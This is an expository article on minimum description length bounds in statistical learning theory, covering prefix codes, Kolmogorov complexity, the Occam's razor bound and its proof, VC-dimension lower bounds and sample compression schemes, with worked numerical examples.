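# Program Length and Generalisation: What Minimum Description Length Bounds Guarantee

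## What are program length, generalisation error and sample complexity?

In statistical learning theory, the minimum description length (MDL) bound relates a prediction rule's error on new data to the number of bits needed to write the rule down. If a rule can be written as a short program and makes no mistakes on its training examples, then with high probability its error rate on new examples is at most roughly the program's length in bits divided by the number of training examples. A 1,000-bit program that fits 100,000 examples should err on no more than about one new example in a hundred. The bound is a quantitative counterpart to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations, and it grew out of work in the 1960s on measuring the information in a single object. The strength of the guarantee depends on the language used to write the rule and on how the data arise.

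### A small learning problem

In a simple example, a source tosses a fair coin three times to produce a string of bits such as 101. It labels the string 1 if it has more 1s than 0s, and 0 otherwise. A learner is given some labelled strings but not the labelling rule, and has to predict the labels of future strings. A hypothesis is a rule that maps each input to a prediction, written here as a program. The learner's language has four programs, each with its own codeword, and the training examples are 000 and 010 (label 0) and 101 and 110 (label 1).

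| Program | Codeword | Length in bits | Training error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Answer with the first bit | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Answer 1 if the number of 1s is odd | 110 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Answer with the majority bit | 111 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Training error is the share of mistakes on the training examples. True error is the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Shortest Program Interpolation Learning*, set up the general problem this way, with bit strings as inputs, labels of 0 or 1 and programs as predictors. The first-bit program gets all four training examples right but fails on 011 and 100, two of the eight equally likely strings. Its true error is therefore 1/4, and so is its generalisation gap, which is true error minus training error. The learner can compute the training column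 of the table but not the last column. A generalisation bound uses what the learner can compute to limit the values in the last column.

More examples would help rule out the first-bit program. Each example contradicts it with probability 1/4, so it fits all n examples with probability (3/4)^n, which is 5.6 per cent for ten examples and 4.2 per cent for eleven. The other two wrong programs fit eleven examples with probabilities of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4 million, so the probability that any wrong program fits all eleven is under 5 per cent. A learner who picks the shortest program that fits therefore needs eleven examples to be 95 per cent sure of a true error below 1/4. For this source and this language, the sample complexity of that goal is eleven. In general, sample complexity is the number of examples sufficient, or necessary, to reach a chosen true error with a chosen confidence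 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

Theorists usually want a number of examples that is enough for every source, but they may let it depend on the hypothesis the learner is trying to match. Shalev-Shwartz's lecture course *Introduction to Machine Learning* calls this non-uniform learning. Guarantees based on program length are of this kind, because matching a longer program may take more examples.

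The calculation assumed that the examples are independent draws from one source and that new examples come from the same source. One draw copied four times would carry only the information of a single example. If the source changed after training so that only 011 and 100 occurred, the first-bit program's error would rise from 1/4 to 1. Grünwald (2007) says in *The Minimum Description Length Principle* that the independence assumption can be weakened a good deal, but that no method of inductive inference can work well unless past and future data share some regularity.

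The problem above is realisable, meaning that some program in the language makes no errors. If the source occasionally flipped a label, no program would be perfect, and a guarantee would have to be agnostic, meaning that it would have to hold without assuming that a perfect program exists.

### Why a code length is a prior

The codewords in the table form a prefix code, in which no codeword begins another. Someone who receives 110100 can split it only into 110, 10 and 0, even without commas. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, contrasts this with the code 0, 10, 01, where 0 begins 01 and the message 010 could be either 0 followed by 10 or 01 followed by 0. An ordinary programming language has the prefix property if every valid program must end with a halt statement or a closing bracket.

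Each codeword of length ℓ is given the weight 2^(−ℓ). The four programs have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Kraft's inequality is the general fact that in any prefix code, finite or infinite, these weights sum to at most 1. Shalev-Shwartz proves it by imagining a fair coin tossed repeatedly, with the outcomes written down as bits, until they form a codeword. The probability of stopping at a given codeword of length ℓ is exactly 2^(−ℓ), because no shorter codeword is a prefix of it, and the probabilities of stopping at different codewords cannot add up to more than 1. The inequality therefore limits how many short codewords a code can have. The weights of the four in the table already add up to 1, so a fifth program could be added only if an existing codeword became longer, for example by changing 111 to 1110 and giving the new program 1111.

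A prior is a set of weights on hypotheses, fixed before the data are seen and summing to at most 1. Every prefix code defines a prior by giving each hypothesis h, with program length |h|, the weight 2^(−|h|). Kraft's inequality ensures that these weights sum to at most 1. Conversely, for any prior P there is a prefix code in which h has a codeword of −log₂ P(h) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Apart from the rounding, code length is the negative base-2 logarithm of the prior weight, so each extra bit halves the weight.

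The choice of language therefore matters. If the four programs had equal weights of 1/4, their codewords would be 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the first-bit program would lose its one-bit advantage over the majority program. Infinitely many hypotheses cannot have equal weights, because any positive weight repeated forever adds up to more than 1, so some programs have to be long. Grünwald gives a simple code for the positive integers in which the number k takes about 2 log₂ k + 1 bits, so 1,000 takes about 21 bits.

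The code must be chosen before the data are seen. Grünwald points out that one can always design a code afterwards that describes the observed data with the single digit 1. Similarly, a learner who sees the sample first can always assign the shortest codeword to whichever program happens to fit it, so the program's short length is not evidence that it will generalise.

### Kolmogorov complexity

A four-program language is too limited for most purposes. The natural replacement is a universal language, such as Python or C, which can express any computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts on a fixed universal machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Program length |h| is the length of one particular program. Many programs compute the same function, and this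 one may not be the shortest, so |h| is only an upper bound on the function's complexity.

Grünwald illustrates the string version with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop can print it. The second records fair coin tosses, and the shortest program for it will almost certainly be little shorter than a print command containing the whole sequence. The third has exactly four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. Its position in an ordered list of all such sequences takes fewer than 7,213 bits to write down, and a short program that generates the list can use that position to recover the sequence.

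Coin tosses are hard to compress because there are too few short descriptions. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) descriptions that are more than k bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 2^k can be compressed by more than k bits. Whatever the description method, fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds N. Writing N down takes only about log₂ N bits, so for large N this second program would be far shorter than N bits, yet it would print a string that no program of N bits or fewer can print. Trying all programs from the shortest upwards also fails, because there is no fixed method for telling whether a given program will ever produce a result, as Kolmogorov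 (1968) observed in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*.

The definition also depends on the choice of programming language, but the invariance theorem bounds the difference this can make. For any two universal languages, there is a constant such that the complexities of every string in the two languages differ by at most that constant, however long the string is. The proof uses an interpreter. If a C program prints the string, then a C interpreter written in Python, followed by the C program, prints it too, and the added length is that of the interpreter.

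Kolmogorov guessed that the constant would be hundreds of bits for reasonable choices of programming language, rather than tens of thousands. The complexity of a text as long as *War and Peace* would then be practically the same under any of them. Grünwald warns that for small data sets the constant can be much larger than the quantity of interest. A difference of 300 bits hardly matters with a million training examples, but it can change the conclusion when there are only two hundred.

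### From universal induction to learning theory

Ray Solomonoff, an American physicist by training, was the first to measure a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest description. In a report of November 1960, he proposed giving a sequence the probability 2^(−n) if its shortest binary description has n digits, as Gács and Vitányi (2011) recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*. He wanted a general theory of prediction, and complexity was a by-product. His first version allowed every binary string as a description, so the weights summed to infinity, a flaw that Kraft's inequality makes easy to see. He corrected it with an ad hoc fix. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) developed the scheme, with prior probabilities that depend on the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who was interested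 in information and randomness, arrived at the same notion of complexity independently and published it in 1965. Gregory Chaitin was a third inventor.

A more practical line of work began in Sydney with Wallace and Boulton (1968), who sought an objective way to judge how well a taxonomy sorts things into classes. In *An information measure for classification*, they proposed that the best classification gives the shortest record of all the measurements. They included the description of the classes in the record's length, because the recipient does not know the classes beforehand. They did this without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, applied a similar criterion to time series, where a single minimisation determines both the number of parameters in a model and their values. Accounts of his influences differ. Gács and Vitányi write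 that, by Rissanen's own account, he built on Solomonoff, whereas Grünwald writes that Rissanen was unaware of Solomonoff at the time and was inspired by Kolmogorov's paper and by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike.

None of these papers gave a guarantee about error on new examples. *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) did, by combining short descriptions with Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, now known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Under this definition, a learner succeeds if, with high probability, its hypothesis has small true error. The paper proved that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations yields a fast learning algorithm. Such methods are called Occam algorithms. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail,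 2023) strengthened it by showing that, for many classes of concepts, if learning is possible at all, an Occam algorithm can do it.

### Three rules under one name

With this ancestry, "MDL" has come to stand for at least three different ways of picking a hypothesis.

The shortest-fitting-program rule selects the shortest program that makes no training errors. Manoj and Srebro call it "minimum program length" or "interpolating MDL", where "interpolating" means that the chosen program fits every training example. The 1987 analysis applies to this rule.

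Rissanen's two-part code balances the simplicity of a hypothesis against its fit to the data. One chooses the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), the bits needed to describe H plus the bits needed to describe the data D given H. If H is a probability distribution, the second part takes −log₂ P(D|H) bits. If H is a classifier, the second part amounts to a list of its training errors. Statisticians mostly use "MDL" in Rissanen's tradition, as Roos does in the encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle*. Grünwald calls the two-part version "crude" and considers it a myth that MDL is only two-part coding. His "refined" MDL also uses one-part codes, which compress the data well whenever some hypothesis in a model fits the data well, without specifying which one.

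Structural risk minimisation (SRM) starts from an error bound and takes the hypothesis for which the bound is lowest. In Shalev-Shwartz's lecture the quantity to minimise is

training error + √( (|h| ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ),

and he calls this the MDL rule, keeping "SRM" for a more general version in which whole classes of hypotheses share a weight. One slide in the same lecture gives the name "Minimum Description Length learning rule" to the shortest zero-error description instead. Peter Grünwald and John Langford, according to Manoj and Srebro, have yet another name for SRM, the "Occam's Razor Bound".

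The three often agree when the data is clean and a short program fits it perfectly, but they differ when a perfect fit requires a long program. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and three candidate programs. In the two-part code, stating the number of errors takes 10 bits, and identifying the examples with errors takes a number of bits equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible error sets. The last column uses δ = 0.05.

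| Program | Length in bits | Training errors | Two-part total in bits | SRM bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 524 | 0.24 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 448 | 0.31 |
| C | 900 | 0 | 910 | 0.56 |

The shortest-fitting-program rule selects C, the two-part code selects B and SRM selects A. The bound for C is also vacuous, because it only guarantees an error rate of at most 0.56 and a coin toss has an error rate of 0.5, though C may still predict well.

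A theorem about one of these rules need not hold for the others. Manoj and Srebro consider the shortest-fitting-program rule well understood in the realisable case, where some program h has zero true error. In that case, a number of examples proportional to |h|/ε is enough for an expected true error of at most ε. With noisy labels, SRM's true error still approaches that of the best program as the data grow, but the other two rules can have a higher true error than that program however many examples they get.

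## Why does a short program that fits the data predict well?

A program with a high true error rarely fits every example in a large training sample. There are also few short programs, so there are few chances for a bad one to fit by luck. The proof of the program-length bound quantifies both observations.

### One program, chosen in advance

Suppose someone picks a hypothesis h with true error e before drawing the sample. It gets any one example right with probability 1 − e. The examples are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and h fits all n of them with probability (1 − e)^n. Because 1 − e is never more than exp(−e),

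(1 − e)^n ≤ exp(−en).

A program that is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs has about a 1 in 170 chance of fitting all of 100 random examples, and about a 1 in 28,500 chance of fitting all of 200.

Setting exp(−en) equal to δ gives e = ln(1/δ)/n. If h makes no mistakes on the n examples, we can state that its true error is at most ln(1/δ)/n, and this procedure produces a false statement with probability at most δ. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) calls this the realisable test set bound, because it applies to a program checked against fresh examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.046 per cent.

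### Choosing after seeing the data

The calculation no longer holds when the learner picks a program because it fits the data. If 1,000 programs each err on 5 per cent of inputs, an average of about six will fit all 100 examples in a sample, and a learner who searches for a perfect fit will find them.

Seldin (2025) gives an extreme case in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. A learner must predict from ID numbers whether each of 2n students has a birthday on an even or an odd day. The learner sees n students drawn at random and may use any assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers. Some assignment always fits the sample perfectly, so the training error is zero. But at least half the students are missing from the sample, and predictions for them are no better than a coin toss, so the expected true error is at least 1/4.

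The standard remedy is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite list of N hypotheses, and call a hypothesis bad if its true error exceeds ε. The probability that at least one bad hypothesis fits the sample of n examples is then at most N·exp(−εn), which is no more than δ once n reaches ln(N/δ)/ε. Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, traces this result to Valiant's original paper on PAC learning.

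The size of the list already measures description length, because specifying one of N hypotheses takes log₂ N bits, rounded up, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) points out. Only the logarithm matters, so a longer list makes little difference. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a list a million times longer adds only about 20 bits. But the formula is useless for an infinite list, and a general-purpose programming language contains infinitely many programs.

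### The proof

The way out is to stop treating all programs alike. Each program h gets a share δ·2^(−|h|) of the permitted failure probability, so longer programs get smaller shares and have to meet a looser limit on their error. Yang and colleagues write out the argument in full:

1. For each program h, define the limit e_h = (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.
2. If the true error of h exceeds e_h, then h fits all n examples with probability at most exp(−n·e_h).
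3. Substituting the definition of e_h gives exp(−n·e_h) = exp(−|h| ln 2) · exp(−ln(1/δ)) = 2^(−|h|) · δ, which is exactly the share of h.
4. By the union bound, the probability that some program fits the sample and also exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the shares, δ·Σ 2^(−|h|).
5. By Kraft's inequality, the weights 2^(−|h|) sum to at most 1, so this probability is at most δ.

Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program h with zero training error satisfies

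true error of h ≤ (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

In the four-program language of the coin-toss example, with δ = 0.05, the shares are 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and 0.00625. The longest programs have three bits, so the bound for any program that fits falls below 1/4 at 21 examples. The direct calculation gave 11 examples, but it used the true errors of the wrong programs, which a learner does not know. The bound holds for every source.

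Solving for n gives the sample complexity. Suppose a target program h* makes no errors and the learner returns the shortest program that fits. The target itself fits, so the returned program is no longer than h*, and its true error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ (|h*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is about 0.69·|h*|/ε examples when the program is long enough for the confidence term to be negligible. The learner can follow the rule without knowing the target's length, and needs a guess at |h*| only to plan the sample size in advance. After seeing the data, the learner can use the length of the returned program in the bound instead, which gives a bound at least as good as the one using |h*|.

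### What the bound gives in numbers

At eight bits per character, a program of 400 bits has 50 characters. The table uses δ = 0.01.

| Program length in bits | Training examples | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10,000 | 2.8% |
| 800 | 10,000 | 5.6% |
| 400 | 28,200 | 1.0% |
| 7,200 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 69% |

Doubling the program's length nearly doubles the bound, and doubling the number of examples halves it. Requiring higher confidence increases the bound much less. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million has the same effect as adding about 13 bits to the program, which raises the bound in the top row only from 2.82 to 2.91 per cent.

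The bound gives a weaker guarantee than an ordinary test. If the learner held back 1,000 of the 10,000 examples and the chosen program made no mistakes on them, the formula for a program chosen in advance would give an upper bound of 0.46 per cent on its error, whatever the program's length. But the learner couldn't then learn from those 1,000 examples, and Langford notes that for some natural combinations of learning problem and algorithm, the additional training examples reduce the true error from 0.5 to 0. A test result also isn't enough to work out why the program succeeded or how many examples a learner should collect.

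### Shorter than the list of labels

For labels of 0 or 1, a bound of 1/2 or more is vacuous. The bound is below 1/2 only if

|h| < n/(2 ln 2) − log₂(1/δ),

or about 0.72n bits, less a few bits for confidence. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 7,207 bits.

The limit is close to n because the labels of n examples are a list of n bits. Kearns and Vazirani, in a textbook chapter also titled *Occam's razor*, observe that a program that fits the sample can reconstruct this list from the inputs alone. If the program is shorter than n bits, it has compressed the labels. A lookup table that stores every training input beside its label also fits, but it is longer than the list of labels, and nobody would expect it to predict labels for inputs it does not contain. Seldin's student example fails in the same way, because an arbitrary assignment to 2n students takes 2n bits, twice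 as many as the list of n labels.

A short program that fits the data is evidence of a real pattern because there are too few short programs to fit more than a tiny share of random label sequences. If the labels were coin tosses, some program ten bits shorter than the list of labels would fit them in fewer than one sample in a thousand. This argument does not rule out chance when the program is as long as the list.

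The factor of 0.72 is a by-product of replacing (1 − e)^n with exp(−en) in the proof. Without that step, the bound becomes

true error of h ≤ 1 − 2^(−(|h| + log₂(1/δ))/n),

which is below 1/2 exactly when |h| + log₂(1/δ) is less than n. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, it is then enough for the program to be seven bits shorter than the list of labels. For short programs the two versions hardly differ: the 400-bit program gets 2.78 per cent instead of 2.82.

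### What the proof assumes

The sum in the last two steps works only because the learner fixes the code before seeing the data. Otherwise each possible sample would have its own set of shares, and the total probability of failure could far exceed δ. Any prior will do if it is fixed in advance. Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks because the weights need not express anyone's beliefs. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, take the weights from a language model when they try to recover a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. In their version of the bound, ln(1/p) replaces |h| ln 2, where p is the program's prior probability. A program with a prior probability of one in a trillion counts as about 40 bits, however many characters it has.

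Multiplying the probabilities for separate examples requires the examples to be independent, and Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his framework. In his example of rain forecasting, consecutive days are not independent, but well-separated days roughly are. New data must also come from the same source as the training data. Seldin warns that a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* may be far less accurate on Twitter.

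The proof covers any program that fits the sample, even if its true error is not zero, so it does not rely on a perfect program existing. Only the sample complexity result uses the realisable assumption, which ensures that the learner will find a program that fits and is no longer than h*. If no program fits, the learner needs the version of the bound that allows for training errors.

The bound depends on the length of the program the learner returns. The guarantee holds simultaneously for every program that fits the data, so the learner may search in any way and return any of them. If it returns an 800-bit program when a 400-bit one would also have fitted, the bound doubles but still holds.

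### Nearly shortest is good enough

Blumer and his co-authors used this freedom in *Occam's razor*. Finding the shortest hypothesis that fits is often too hard, so their theorem requires only one that is much shorter than the data. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) take the same approach in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* because finding the simplest explanation is in general NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works.

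An example from Kearns and Vazirani's chapter, with numbers added, shows how this helps. Suppose each input has 1,000 yes-or-no features, and the true rule gives the label 1 when five particular conditions all hold, such as "feature 12 is on" and "feature 40 is off". There are 2,000 possible conditions, so a learner can name one in 11 bits. Stating how many conditions a rule has takes another 11 bits, so the true rule is 11 + 5 × 11 = 66 bits long.

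Finding the shortest rule of this kind that fits the sample is NP-hard, but a greedy method comes reasonably close. It first discards every condition that fails on some example labelled 1. It then repeatedly picks the condition that rules out the most examples labelled 0 that are not yet ruled out. The five true conditions together rule out all of the 0s, so at each step some available condition rules out at least a fifth of those left. With 10,000 examples, the method finishes after at most 42 picks. Its rule takes up to 473 bits, about seven times the 66 bits of the true rule. At that length, the bound with δ = 0.01 is 3.3 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the true rule.

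The general theorem lets the returned program grow with the sample, provided that it grows more slowly than the sample does. Let s be the length of the target, and suppose the algorithm always returns a program that fits and has at most s^a·n^b bits, where a and b are constants and b is less than 1. Substituting this length into the bound gives

(s^a ln 2) / n^(1−b) + ln(1/δ) / n,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, state the resulting sample complexity as the larger of (2/ε) ln(1/δ) and (2 ln 2 · s^a/ε)^(1/(1−b)). If the algorithm also runs in polynomial time, then the whole learning process does too. Li and colleagues sum up the theorem by saying that in order to learn, it suffices to compress.

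The theorem applies even when compression is slight, but the number of examples required can then be enormous. For a 400-bit target, an error of 1 per cent and a = 1, the formula gives about 55,000 examples when b = 0 and about 3 billion when b = 1/2. The exponent 1/(1 − b) grows without limit as b approaches 1. Kearns and Vazirani take this as a sign that a hypothesis loses its predictive power as its length approaches that of the data.

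A program may also be long only because it is redundant, and then its length overstates the number of examples needed. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by counting the bits needed to describe the returned hypothesis to someone who already knows the target. The proof still holds because the target does not depend on the sample. A learner cannot compute this count, but a theorist can use it to calculate how many examples suffice. Li and colleagues apply it to a model of DNA sequencing, in which the target is a string of 3 billion letters and the examples are random fragments of about 500 letters. Laboratories routinely merge the fragments with the largest overlaps, which may produce a string twice as long as necessary. Someone with the true string could describe the merged one fairly briefly by giving the positions of the fragments at the edges of each overlapping group. Using the length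 of that description instead of the merged string's full length cuts the sufficient number of fragments by a factor of about seven.

### What the 99 per cent refers to

With δ = 0.01, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent over the draw of the sample. If 1,000 teams each collect their own 10,000 examples from the same source, then on average, at most ten teams will have a sample where some program fits the data but has an error rate on new examples above its limit. For every other team, the limits hold for all the programs that fit, so the team can choose any of them.

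The theorem's 99 per cent is a probability over samples, so a particular program that fits does not necessarily have a 99 per cent chance of obeying its bound. If the labels are coin tosses, for example, every program has a true error of 1/2. A 400-bit program will almost never fit 10,000 such labels, but whenever one does, its bound of 2.8 per cent is certain to be wrong. The theorem still holds because such samples almost never occur.

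Assigning a probability to the program itself requires an assumption about where targets come from. Chan and Cotterell prove an error bound that does not need this assumption and holds over the draw of the sample, whatever the target is. They also show that if the prior accurately describes how targets arise, so that the target is a random draw from it, the updated prior gives the exact probability that the returned program agrees with the target on the whole sample.

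### Whether a better bound is possible

Langford proved that the union bound is nearly tight for some learning problems, even though it adds up probabilities as if no two programs could fail on the same sample. For any finite prior, any number of examples and any δ, he constructs a source for which some program violates its bound with probability at least δ − δ². With δ = 0.01, the theorem allows failure in at most 1 per cent of samples, and in Langford's construction it occurs in at least 0.99 per cent.

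For the case of zero training errors, the construction makes the label a fair coin toss. Each input has one feature for every program, and each program outputs its own feature as its prediction. The feature for program h disagrees with the label with probability equal to the exact bound for h, the version without the exponential approximation, so h fits all n examples with probability δ·P(h), where P(h) is its prior weight. Because the features err independently, the programs' fits are also independent, and two programs seldom both fit all the examples. The probability that at least one program does is therefore almost as large as the sum of the separate probabilities.

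So nobody can improve the bound much using only the number of examples, δ, the prior weights and the number of training errors. Extra information about the problem can still help a great deal. In Langford's example, every program in the language computes the same function, so the formula for a single program chosen in advance applies. For a 400-bit program with 10,000 examples, the bound drops from 2.8 to 0.046 per cent. Real programs lie between these extremes, because many of them make nearly the same predictions.

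Langford also tried the bound on decision trees, using the version that allows for training errors. He described each tree as the sequence of data-dependent choices the learning algorithm made while building it. He trained on all the data for this bound, and compared its guarantees with those from holding back a fifth of the data as a test set. The program-length bound was never vacuous, and on some of the smaller data sets it gave the better guarantee.

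## Does a long program always need many examples?

Under the program-length bound, about 0.69·|h*|/ε examples are enough to learn a target program h*. A learner sometimes needs nearly that many but can sometimes manage with a tiny fraction of them, depending mainly on how much each bit of the program affects the labels.

### When every bit matters

Suppose each input is a string of 999 bits and its label depends only on how many 1s it contains. The count can be anything from 0 to 999, so each rule is a table of 1,000 bits, one label for each count, and there are 2^1,000 such rules. If we take one string for each count, the rules can label these 1,000 strings in every possible way, so even when we know the correct labels of 999 of them, the last could still have either label.

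A class of hypotheses *shatters* a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, written d, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. The count rules have d = 1,000. They cannot shatter 1,001 strings, because two of the strings would contain the same number of 1s and so always get the same label.

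Shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d hypotheses, one for each labelling. The VC dimension of a finite class H is therefore at most log₂|H|, the number of bits needed to name one of its members. For the count rules, the two are equal.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, turned the VC dimension into a minimum number of examples. Suppose a learner must reach a true error of ε with confidence 1 − δ, whatever the source and whichever member of the class is the target. If d is at least 2, ε at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100, it needs at least

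(d − 1) / (32ε)

examples. Unlimited computing time does not help, and neither does permission to return hypotheses from outside the class.

The proof uses a source that produces one of the shattered inputs with probability 1 − 8ε and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. For the count rules with ε = 1 per cent, each of these rare inputs turns up about once in 12,500 draws. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples contains on average only (d − 1)/4 draws of rare inputs, and with probability at least 7.9 per cent it misses at least half of the rare inputs. Half of the rules that fit the sample give any particular unseen input the label 1 and half give it 0, so any prediction for that input is wrong for half of these rules. When the sample misses at least half of the rare inputs, the learner's error, averaged over these rules, is therefore at least 8ε × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2ε. A learner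 that gets the common input right never has an error above 8ε, so its error can average 2ε only if it exceeds ε more than a seventh of the time. Multiplying 7.9 per cent by a seventh gives just over 1 per cent, so for at least one rule in the class the learner's error exceeds ε with probability greater than δ.

For the count rules, with an error of 1 per cent and δ = 0.01, the minimum is 3,122 examples, and the length bound guarantees that 69,775 are enough. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the constant by a factor of 8/3, which raises the minimum to about 8,300. If the learner only has to reach an average error of 1 per cent, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues report a minimum of (d − 1)/(2eε), where e is about 2.718, or roughly 18,400 examples. The length bound is therefore within a modest constant factor of the minimum for this class.

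It is also right in the same sense for general-purpose languages. A program can contain a table of labels and a fixed routine that looks them up, so the programs of up to k bits shatter almost k inputs. They cannot shatter more than k, because a prefix code has at most 2^k codewords of k bits or fewer. For long programs as a group, no learner can beat the length bound by more than a constant factor on every source.

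A single long program does not by itself require many examples. A learner that ignores its data and always returns one particular 1,000-bit table makes no errors when that table is the target, so a minimum number of examples makes sense only for a class of possible targets. The number needed also depends on how the inputs are generated. If fair coin tosses produce the 999-bit strings, more than 99 per cent of them contain between 459 and 540 ones, and the learner needs only the 82 table entries for those counts to get its error below 1 per cent.

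A cruder counting argument applies when the learner must find the target exactly. On fixed inputs, n one-bit labels can form at most 2^n different sequences, so a deterministic learner can give at most 2^n different answers. If the class contains more than 2^n functions, the learner never returns some of them. Identifying the target among the 2^1,000 count rules therefore takes at least 1,000 labels. But a learner that may err on 1 per cent of inputs does not have to identify the target exactly, and for some classes it needs far fewer labels.

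### A million digits that hardly matter

A threshold rule gives a number x between 0 and 1 the label 1 if x is below a cut-off c, and the label 0 otherwise. Let c have a million binary digits, each chosen by a coin toss. Almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits can produce c. With |h*| = 1,000,000, ε = 1 per cent and δ = 0.01, the length bound requires about 69 million examples.

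About 530 are enough. The learner finds the largest example labelled 1 and the smallest example labelled 0, and puts its cut-off anywhere between them. Mark off a strip just below c that contains 1 per cent of the probability, and another just above it. If at least one example falls in each strip, the learner's cut-off lies within the strips, on one side of c or the other, and its error is at most 1 per cent. The probability that all n examples miss a given strip is at most exp(−εn), so the probability that they miss at least one of the two is at most 2·exp(−εn). This is no more than δ once

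n ≥ ln(2/δ)/ε,

which comes to 530. The number of digits in c does not appear in the formula.

The VC dimension reflects this. Thresholds shatter any single point, but no threshold can label the smaller of two numbers 0 and the larger 1, so d = 1. Li and colleagues give a general upper bound of (4/ε)(d log(12/ε) + log(2/δ)) examples for a learner that returns any member of the class that fits. Here it comes to about 7,100 examples, well above 530 but far below 69 million. They also point out that length can be much larger than VC dimension. For functions of b-bit inputs, log₂|H| lies between d and roughly b·d. The count rules are at the lower end of this range, and thresholds on million-digit numbers are at the upper end.

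The length bound still holds for the threshold, and it gives a sensible answer if we apply it to a program that rounds c. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and we round c to 30 binary digits, the rounded rule disagrees with the true one on fewer than one input in a billion, so it will almost certainly fit a sample of a few thousand examples. If the code uses 10 bits to state how many digits follow, the rounded rule is 40 bits long. The shortest program that fits is then at most 40 bits long, and at that length the bound falls to 1 per cent with 3,233 examples.

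This works for any target that has a short approximation. If a program g differs from the target on a share η of inputs, it fits all n examples with probability at least 1 − nη. So when nη is small, the sample complexity formula can use |g| in place of |h*|. The bound depends on the length of the hypothesis that the learner returns, and the target may be far longer. Each further digit of the threshold halves the share of inputs that the remaining digits can affect, so the later digits matter little. The table of the count rules has no such unimportant digits under the source in the lower-bound proof, because every entry except one applies to an equally large share of the inputs.

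A learning method can return a long program without needing many examples. Li and colleagues apply their measure of length, the bits needed by someone who already knows the target, to rules that require several conditions to hold at once. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no features, and the true rule requires 9,900 of them to have particular values. The standard learning method is the first step of the greedy method on its own. It starts with 20,000 possible conditions, "on" and "off" for each feature, and keeps all those that no example labelled 1 contradicts, which always include the true ones. After one example labelled 1, only the conditions on the 100 irrelevant features are uncertain, and for each of these features the method can keep "on", keep "off" or keep neither. Someone who knows the target therefore needs only 159 bits to identify the returned rule among about 3^100 possibilities.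 Naming one of all 3^10,000 rules over these features would take 15,850 bits. A union bound over the smaller set guarantees an error of at most 1 per cent from about 11,400 examples, compared with 1.1 million for the full set.

Li and colleagues conclude that, contrary to common belief, this simple method often has a better guarantee than the greedy search for a short rule when the target has many conditions.

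### Describing a rule by a few examples

Rounding the threshold works only if the inputs are spread out. If every input agrees with c in its first 500,000 digits, a 30-digit cut-off puts them all on the same side. The strip argument still gives 530 examples, because it makes no assumption about where the inputs lie. The learner can use one of its training examples as the cut-off. That number may have a million digits, but anyone who has the sample can identify it by its position in the list, which takes 10 or 11 bits if there are 1,200 examples.

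A *sample compression scheme* generalises this trick. A compressor receives a labelled sample, keeps at most k of the examples and may add a message of up to ℓ bits. A reconstructor must then use only these to produce a hypothesis that correctly labels every example in the original sample, including those the compressor discarded. The size of the scheme is k + ℓ, which must not grow with the sample. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, describe program length as the special case in which the compressor keeps no examples and puts everything in the message. A single retained example can specify any of infinitely many thresholds, while a message of bounded length can specify only finitely many hypotheses.

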